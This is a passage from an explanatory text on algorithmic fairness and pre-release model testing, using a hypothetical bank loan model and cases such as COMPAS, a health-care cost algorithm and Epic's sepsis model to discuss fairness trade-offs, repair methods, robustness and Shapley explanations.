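| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The model approves the same share of people who would repay in both groups, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both. But the false positive rates differ by 0.27, so the gate would block the model. The formula is arithmetic, so it still holds after retraining.

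This explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. According to the records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Base rates also differed for a model that the city of Amsterdam built to check welfare applications.

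### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's result for yes-or-no decisions is that if two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be equal. The formula allows exceptions only for a model that makes no false positives or one that makes no correct positive predictions.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that estimate probabilities. They set three conditions:

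- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive.
- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives do too.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. A second theorem covers approximate fairness. As the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must approach one of those two cases.

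Equalised odds is still possible under both results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, compared with 26.7% and 28.2% in the first group. Both gaps would be within a limit of 0.05. But by Chouldechova's formula, the second group's PPV drops from 68.5% to about 54%. If these were loans, nearly half of the second group's approved borrowers would default, which could hurt them as well as the bank.

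A more accurate model also eases the conflict. If the true positive rate stays at 0.7, as in the table, but the PPV rises to 0.9, the false positive rates become 0.078 and 0.033. The two groups then differ by less than 0.05 on all three measures, despite their unequal base rates.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that, with a tolerance of 0.05, many combinations of error rates and PPV satisfy all three measures when base rates differ by less than 0.2. Results on real data varied, and they found no acceptable selection for a German exam on which 27% of rural students and 9% of urban ones had the predicted outcome. Where their search did find an acceptable selection, it used the true outcomes to choose people, so a model limited to the information available beforehand might not find one.

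The bank's policy contains another conflict, which neither theorem covers. It requires both the demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference to be at most 0.05. With base rates of 60% and 40%, a model can meet both limits only if its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by no more than 0.5 in group A. The original loan model had rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a difference of 0.7. To pass, it would have to become worse at telling the two kinds of applicant apart, at least in group A.

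A fairness measure can even improve while nobody is treated better. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate falls if more low-risk defendants enter the data and courts release them. The rate falls because the same number of wrongly detained people is divided by a larger total.

With so many measures available, a team that chooses one after seeing the results can often find one that its model passes. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) recommends examining how much such choices in design and evaluation change a model's fairness scores. Huang and Hooker go further and require the auditor to fix the measure, groups, limit and sample size before looking at the data. The bank's staff must then agree on these early, when they may not yet know what any model can achieve. If they later find they chose badly, as the bank did with its two limits, they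 can change the rule, but they should then test the model on data they did not use to make the change.

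## What has to change when a model fails a fairness check?

Version 12 of the bank's loan model failed its release gate with an equalised odds difference of 0.15. Blocking the release didn't make the model fairer, so the bank now has to decide what to change. From the latest stage to the earliest, it could change the decision threshold, the training method, the training data, or the outcome the model predicts. Assume the bank has dropped its demographic parity limit, which conflicted with its equalised odds limit, and only needs to reduce the equalised odds difference to 0.05.

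### Moving the threshold

The model gives each applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold. Setting a different threshold for each group is a simple form of post-processing. (There are others, such as Meta's change to how it delivers adverts.) Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose the thresholds so that the groups' error rates match. Their method needs each test applicant's score, group and actual outcome, but not the training code:

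1. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold.
2. Find the pairs of rates that every group can reach.
3. Choose the pair whose errors cost least.
4. Give each group the threshold that produces this pair. If no single threshold does, use two. Approve everyone above the higher one, refuse everyone below the lower one, and decide at random, with a fixed probability, for those in between.

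Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, doesn't need the random decisions.

The table shows the bank's options for the 200 applicants from the earlier example. The figures for the new thresholds are invented, but they follow the pattern real ones would, since a lower threshold admits more people of both kinds.

| Change | Group A: true, false positive rate | Group B: true, false positive rate | Equalised odds difference | Correct decisions |
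|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 20% | 75%, 20% | 0.15 | 164 |
| Lower B's threshold | 90%, 20% | 90%, 35% | 0.15 | 161 |
| Change some of A's decisions at random | 75%, 20% | 75%, 20% | 0 | 155 |
| Raise A's threshold | 80%, 15% | 75%, 20% | 0.05 | 160 |
| Lower both thresholds | 92%, 30% | 90%, 35% | 0.05 | 158 |

Lowering group B's threshold achieves equal opportunity, and six more creditworthy people in group B get loans. But nine more people who would default also get loans, so the false positive rates now differ between groups and the model still fails the fairness check.

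To remove both gaps, the bank could randomly refuse 17% of the people in group A whom the model approves and approve 4% of those it refuses. No other method of equalising both rates from the model's yes-or-no decisions produces more correct decisions. But nobody in group B gains a loan, and nine creditworthy people in group A lose one.

The repairs in the last two rows both pass the gate with nearly the same accuracy, but they would affect applicants very differently. Raising group A's threshold takes loans away from group A and gives no additional loans to group B. Lowering both thresholds gives loans to 7 more creditworthy people and to 13 more who would default. Software that maximises accuracy would raise group A's threshold, so a person at the bank should check who gains and loses before accepting a repair.

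Hardt and colleagues calculated what such repairs would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed that a loan is worth making if the chance of default is below 18%. Using one threshold for everyone would earn the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduces profit because the lender's decisions for every group can be no more accurate than those for the group whose defaults the score predicts worst. These figures are calculated from past data, and no lender changed its thresholds.

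### The evidence for late repair

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested many researchers' assumption that such a simple repair must be worse than building fairness into training. For each of 11 evaluation tasks on six datasets, they used 20 training methods with 50 random settings each, which produced 11,000 models. Four were ordinary methods, such as gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees. The other 16 combined an ordinary method with a technique that altered the data or the training to make the model fairer. The main tests used US census survey data with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task and compared error rates across four racial groups.

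Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly but let other methods leave a gap. The researchers also started from different underlying models, so a method could look good only because its model was more accurate to begin with.

To correct the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that allows a gap of any chosen size. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which sets each fairness-trained model's group thresholds to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This showed how good the model's scores were. They then picked the most accurate model for each task and set new group thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.

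On test data, this model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every size of error-rate gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The result also held for a comparison of only two racial groups and for a separate survey of medical spending. These findings are strong evidence that a team with a good model can close an error-rate gap at the end of the pipeline and lose no more accuracy than it would by retraining for fairness.

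The result also fits the theory. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available information, thresholds set on those scores give close to the best possible fair decisions. If the loss from a single error is at most 1, the average extra loss is at most 2√2 × d, where d measures how far the model's scores are from the ideal ones. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome, between the share of people the model's scores put above the threshold and the share the ideal scores do. Gradient boosting on large tables probably produces scores close to the ideal.

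A bank should still be careful about relying on this result. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate starting model came from one of the fairness methods, so someone had already changed how the model was trained. Cruz and Hardt suggest these methods sometimes produce better scores, perhaps because they use more computing time. The study also covers only tabular data, not images or text, and measures fairness only by gaps in error rates. For the census tasks, Cruz and Hardt set thresholds using at least 120,000 records, whereas the bank's test data include only 40 people in group B who would repay. A threshold chosen to close the gap in the test data might therefore leave a large gap among future applicants.

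Even with perfect thresholds for each group, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, and the law may forbid it to use race this way. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of US lenders' fairness programmes, notes that lenders may not base lending decisions on protected characteristics such as race. Setting a lower threshold for one race appears to do that, even if the bank means well.

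### Changing how the model trains

If the bank changes the training instead, it can often use group data only while building and testing the model, and treat applicants alike afterwards.

Reweighting is the simplest way. Suppose the training data have the same proportions as the test data, so 60 of every 100 people in group A repaid and 40 of every 100 in group B. If repayment were unrelated to group, there would be 50 in each. The bank gives each person a weight equal to the expected number divided by the actual one:

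| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| Group B | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |

Reweighting assigns weights to the people in the training data, then retrains the model so that people with larger weights influence it more. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare model, and Hossain and colleagues used a version of it on their heart-disease model.

The weights bring the two groups' approval rates closer together. They aren't designed to equalise error rates, so the bank has to rerun its test to see whether the equalised odds difference has fallen. The model may also now overestimate how many people in group B will repay.

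In-training methods aim at the chosen measure directly. A common approach is to minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much the gap matters. With λ at zero the model trains as usual, and raising it trades accuracy for a smaller gap. Engineers try several values and compare the results. Another approach, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model, measures the gaps, makes the errors that cause them more costly and trains again, many times. Cruz and Hardt found that it took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

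Retraining can improve how a model ranks applicants within a group, which changing the group's threshold can't do. If a model learns mostly from group A, it may rank many reliable payers in group B below group B applicants who will default, and then every threshold for group B gives poor results. Giving group B more influence in training may improve the ranking. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that this advantage is small when a flexible model is trained on a million records. It could be larger for a bank with a simple model and few records from group B, a case their study didn't cover.

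### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The bank could also keep its training method and run it many times. Training usually involves chance, for example in which records the software samples, so each run produces a slightly different model. Two of these models can be equally accurate overall and still approve different people. In a search for a less discriminatory alternative, the bank trains many candidate models, discards those that aren't accurate enough, and picks the one with the smallest disparity. Some of the lenders in *The Fair Lending Model* train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance. Others search much less, and participants complained that regulators had given no clear guidance on how to test for disparities.

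In principle, the loan model could be improved a lot. A rule that knew who would repay could approve 40 creditworthy people in each group and nobody else. Approval rates would then be equal, and 180 of 200 decisions would be correct, compared with the loan model's 164. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that such alternatives exist unless the original model is already extremely accurate. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Getting close to it is much easier, at least for someone who knows the whole population. But a real bank doesn't know who will repay, so it may be unable to train a model that is possible in theory.

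Laufer and colleagues then tested a simple search. They trained 100 candidates, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates (the share of people who receive the favourable prediction) on one dataset, and evaluated it on another. On the Adult income data, the search cut the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. It also made random forests, which combine many decision trees, slightly more useful to the company, but it made logistic regression, a simpler method, less useful. On the much smaller German Credit data, no reduction was statistically significant. The chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 on new data only about 1% of the time, which is no better than picking one at random.

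Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied when a company can reasonably stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In their method, the company stops when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost. The expected benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither number, so the method uses the models already trained to calculate an upper limit on the expected benefit. The company could show a court this calculation as evidence that it searched properly.

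In tests on public income, employment and mortgage data, disparities often varied by about 20% between the most and least discriminatory models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training cost about $0.00004 per model.

These results look more encouraging than the earlier ones partly because they measure something different. The 20% is the gap between the extremes among 5,000 models, and a bank that picks its model using a noisy test won't capture all of it. Hays and colleagues also trained on samples of only 3,000 records. Lenders hold hundreds of thousands or millions, and the researchers expect models trained on that much data to vary less, so repeated training might gain less. Their guarantee covers only one training procedure, so a bank that stops after 60 models won't have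 learned what better data would do.

The search is also harder because the bank has no labels for people it refused, so it can't compare two models' accuracy on them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists in this situation. An outsider's task is harder still because, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the company's trained model or a large part of its training data.

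The idea of a less discriminatory alternative comes from US discrimination law. Laufer and colleagues describe three steps in a disparate impact case, which challenges a policy that looks neutral but harms a protected group. First, the claimant shows a disparity. The company then argues that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by presenting an alternative that meets that need with less disparity.

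For credit, the US government has withdrawn its support for this argument. Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in effect since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Another firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), warns that courts may disagree with the rule. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, Berry reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

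The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued on 29 October to challenge it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second suit against the rule that Law360 has reported. Meanwhile, California's legislature has passed a bill to step up state enforcement. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the federal retreat.

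For now, US lenders face less federal pressure to search for a fairer model. But the new rule still prohibits intentionally treating people differently, as the National Consumer Law Center explains, so separate thresholds by race remain legally risky. Searching for a fairer model carries less of this risk because the chosen model doesn't have to use race.

### Changing the data and features

If every candidate model does badly for group B, the bank may not know enough about the people in it. Many might have short credit histories, so that good and bad payers look alike. No threshold or weight can separate them, but records of rent payments might. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using their own post-processing method only when that is no longer possible. In their credit data, the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups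 than for white people.

To find out what is missing, the bank can train the model on a quarter, half and then all of its records from group B. If errors for group B are still falling when the model uses all the records, more records would probably help. If errors have levelled off, the bank needs new kinds of information. Collecting more records is slow because the bank has to make the loans first.

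Some methods edit the existing data automatically instead. For example, a correlation remover removes the part of each input that is correlated with group membership. In Cruz and Hardt's comparison, methods that altered the data gave a worse balance of fairness and accuracy than the best in-training methods. Deleting the protected attribute alone achieves little, since other inputs often reveal it.

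The bank can't tell from the fairness score which inputs to remove. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases that show why. In one, the model lowers people's scores for something like the language they speak at home, which reveals their group but adds nothing else about whether they will repay. In the other, it uses only something like income, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. The scores, groups and outcomes have the same statistics in both cases, so every measure that a gate calculates from them is also the same. Someone who understands lending has to examine the inputs and decide which to remove.

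### Changing what the model predicts

All these repairs assume the bank has chosen the right outcome to predict. If it hasn't, the fairness check uses the wrong outcome too, and the model may pass.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. They studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

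The algorithm, which didn't use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A fairness check that compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

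Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
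| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was what the programme needed. A lower threshold for Black patients could also have raised their share, but the algorithm would still have ranked them by cost, so the extra places would have gone to the most expensive Black patients, who were not necessarily the sickest.

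According to the study's best-known figure, removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this in a simulation, replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity rather than the results of a new model.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined health with cost, and they kept the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result also came from stored data. The manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a future version, and the study doesn't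 report what happened to patients afterwards.

One result comes from real use, where doctors helped decide whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference that was not statistically significant. Enrolling the patients whom the new model predicted to be sickest would have raised the share to 26.9%. Human review therefore corrected little of the bias, even though the doctors could see patients' records.

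The bank could make a similar mistake if it defined a good borrower as someone who pays every instalment on time. People with irregular wages might often pay a few days late but repay in full. If more of them belong to group B, the model will learn to refuse them, and the gate will count those refusals as correct. To fix this, the bank would have to change that definition, relabel its old loans and retrain the model. The engineers could reuse most of their code, but they would need lending staff to tell them which late payers were good customers.

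## What can robustness tests and explanations show before release?

The fairness checks described so far measure how a model treats people who resemble those in its test data. Robustness tests measure how well the model works when its inputs differ from the test data, and explanations estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Both can expose a model that scores well for a reason that won't hold in use, such as a hospital model that identifies sick patients mainly from the tests doctors have already ordered for them.

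### Three kinds of robustness test

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any conditions, according to Bayram and Ahmed's *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024). Nobody can test a model under every condition, so the bank has to decide which conditions matter for its loans.

The bank could start by perturbing inputs, which means changing them slightly in ways that shouldn't affect the decision. For example, it could round each applicant's income to the nearest £100 and count how many decisions change. This test only compares the model's decisions before and after the change, so the bank doesn't need ground truth and can include applicants it once refused. But someone has to decide which changes shouldn't matter. If an applicant moves to a street with lower house prices, lending staff may disagree about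 whether the score should stay the same.

The bank could also test the model on subpopulations, such as self-employed people. This works like a fairness check, except that the groups needn't differ in a protected attribute. The bank could also test the model on data from another site, such as loans from a region that supplied no training data. Both tests need labelled records, and another site may label its records differently.

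Many teams concentrate on accuracy. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test. About 19% of the 128 answers concerned accuracy and similar measures, roughly three times the share of any other property.

### Models with the same score that behave differently

If a pipeline can produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, that accuracy can't determine which model to release. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

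One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the data show growth of 0.25 per day, β = 0.50 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both fit perfectly. But the first pair implies that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 36%. More data from the same early weeks wouldn't help to choose between them.

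D'Amour and colleagues then trained sets of nearly identical models. Many differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values.

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers, different seeds | Average accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
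| 10 models that detect eye disease, different seeds | Similar results | Results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data |
| 15 models that predict kidney injury, different seeds and network types | Scores between 34.6 and 36.6 | Lower and more varied scores after researchers shifted the recorded times and removed some blood tests |

In the kidney case, two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions under the stress test, mostly for different patients or at different times. Simple models have the problem too. Among 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genes, accuracy on British people was a poor guide to accuracy on people from other backgrounds.

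The evidence on skin colour is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to classify skin conditions and examined how much their accuracy varied within each of four skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation in three skin types. In the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, which isn't surprising across four tests.

Suppose the bank adds a stress test to its release gate, which then blocks a new loan model because rounding incomes changed 9% of decisions. The developers know what went wrong but not how to train a better model. If they retrain with another seed, the next model might pass by luck and fail under a condition nobody tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another.

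Developers can train many models and keep the one that does best in stress tests, without changing the training code. The bank's search for a less discriminatory model relied on the same kind of variation among models. But even the best model may perform poorly. If the image classifiers' results follow a normal distribution, the best of the 50 would classify only about 25% of the pixelated images correctly.

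To do better, developers have to add a requirement to the training itself, and they need to understand the subject to choose it. Hospitals often run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones when a patient worries the staff, so the timing of a test partly reflects the hospital's routine. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the timestamps, it did just as well in the ordinary evaluation. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that such a requirement needn't reduce accuracy.

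Later work is somewhat more encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy usually did better on changed data too, though there were exceptions for some kinds of change. This is consistent with the earlier result, because D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same ordinary accuracy.

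In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repaired some image models with little computation by retraining only the last layer. A model that identifies birds may rely on the background, because most waterbirds in its training photographs are on water. For the retraining, the researchers used a small set of photographs in which the background no longer predicted the type of bird. The models then did about as well as those from much more elaborate methods. However, developers must already know which shortcut the model takes and collect examples where it fails.

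### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis had this kind of shortcut, and its developer's own tests didn't reveal it. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

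The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted inputs. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

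Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts went on to have sepsis.

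Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic defined sepsis when it trained the model. As he explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after sepsis began.

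According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the local tuning that hospitals should do first. A low threshold could explain the false alarms but not the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added, and staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find each of them.

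A second Michigan study, in 2024, tested for the shortcut directly by limiting which of the model's scores counted. Over the whole hospital stay, the model gave the higher-risk patient the higher score 87% of the time. Before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%, and before anyone had ordered a blood culture it was 53%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' existing concerns about the patient. Epic could have run this test on its existing records before release.

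Results elsewhere were also poor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Conditions can also change after release. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained that there were too many.

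### What Epic changed

Epic told reporters in June 2022 that hospitals using an updated sepsis model were getting timelier alerts and fewer false positives (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). Version 2, released that November, was a new model that used gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

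Independent results for the new version are much better than for the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version had higher AUCs at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of sepsis).

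These results come from live use, so alerts may have influenced the labels. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new model was introduced.

Two other studies avoided the problem by running the model silently, so clinicians never saw its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version at three hospitals near Boston.

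| Study of version 2 | AUC per hospital stay | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, tuned to each site | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (sepsis within 4 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues, trained locally | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 0.84 (within 8 hours, the definition used in training) |
| Tuttle and colleagues, no local training | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

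The two columns differ because the model makes many predictions during one stay. To judge the model per stay, Tuttle and colleagues took a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. The model raised six false alerts for every true one when judged per stay and 24 when judged per prediction. Local training may explain why the other two studies found better results per prediction. The method may also explain it, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance for each hour of the stay and averaged it.

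Test results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three standard definitions, which identified between 2,366 and 5,832 cases among the same patients. If a release check required an AUC of at least 0.90, the model would pass under only one of the three definitions.

Thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The model's errors also vary by age. At Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, it missed 65% of cases among the youngest adults, although there were only 54 such cases, and raised false alarms for 32% of people over 69 who didn't have sepsis.

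External tests exposed the first version's faults, but to produce a better model, Epic had to change the outcome it predicted and how it was trained. Hospitals also had to adopt the new version. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

### How Shapley values explain a score

A clinician might have spotted the shortcut sooner if an explanation had shown that antibiotic orders were raising patients' scores. A common method uses Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the difference between one person's score and the average score. They come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

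Suppose the loan model uses only income and postcode. Its average score is 0.30. For one applicant, the score is 0.50 if the model knows only the income, 0.40 if it knows only the postcode, and 0.80 if it knows both. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
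| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The contributions add up to 0.50, the gap between 0.30 and 0.80. With n inputs, the general formula is:

contribution of input i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only those inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the answer.

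These numbers have no pass mark. Contributions always add up to the right total, even for a terrible model. Whether a contribution of 0.20 from postcode is too much depends on whether postcode reflects local house prices or stands in for ethnicity, which the calculation can't show.

The numbers are also easy to misread. The applicant would score 0.50 with income alone, but someone might subtract the postcode's 0.20 and conclude that the score without it would be 0.60. If the approval threshold were 0.55, that mistake would turn a refusal into an approval.

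### Why explanations disagree

A real model normally needs a value for every input, so to estimate the score when only the postcode is known, the software has to fill in the income. It can use incomes from all applicants, or only from applicants with the same postcode. Suppose a different model ignores postcodes and gives someone a score of 0.50, against an average of 0.30. Under the first method, income contributes 0.20 and the postcode nothing. Under the second, the postcode provides information about income, so knowing it alone might raise the expected score to 0.40. Income then contributes 0.15 and the postcode 0.05.

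Both calculations are correct, but the first shows which inputs the model uses, while the second shows what someone could infer about its score from the inputs. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses postcodes should choose the first, but a bank worried about inputs that stand in for ethnicity may want both.

Other methods differ more; LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed and that practitioners resolved these conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. A team could therefore choose the explanation that makes its model look best, just as it could choose a convenient fairness measure.

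### Do explanations help people find faults?

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Data scientists' job includes finding faults in models, so a manager who reads the same charts before approving a release may do no better.

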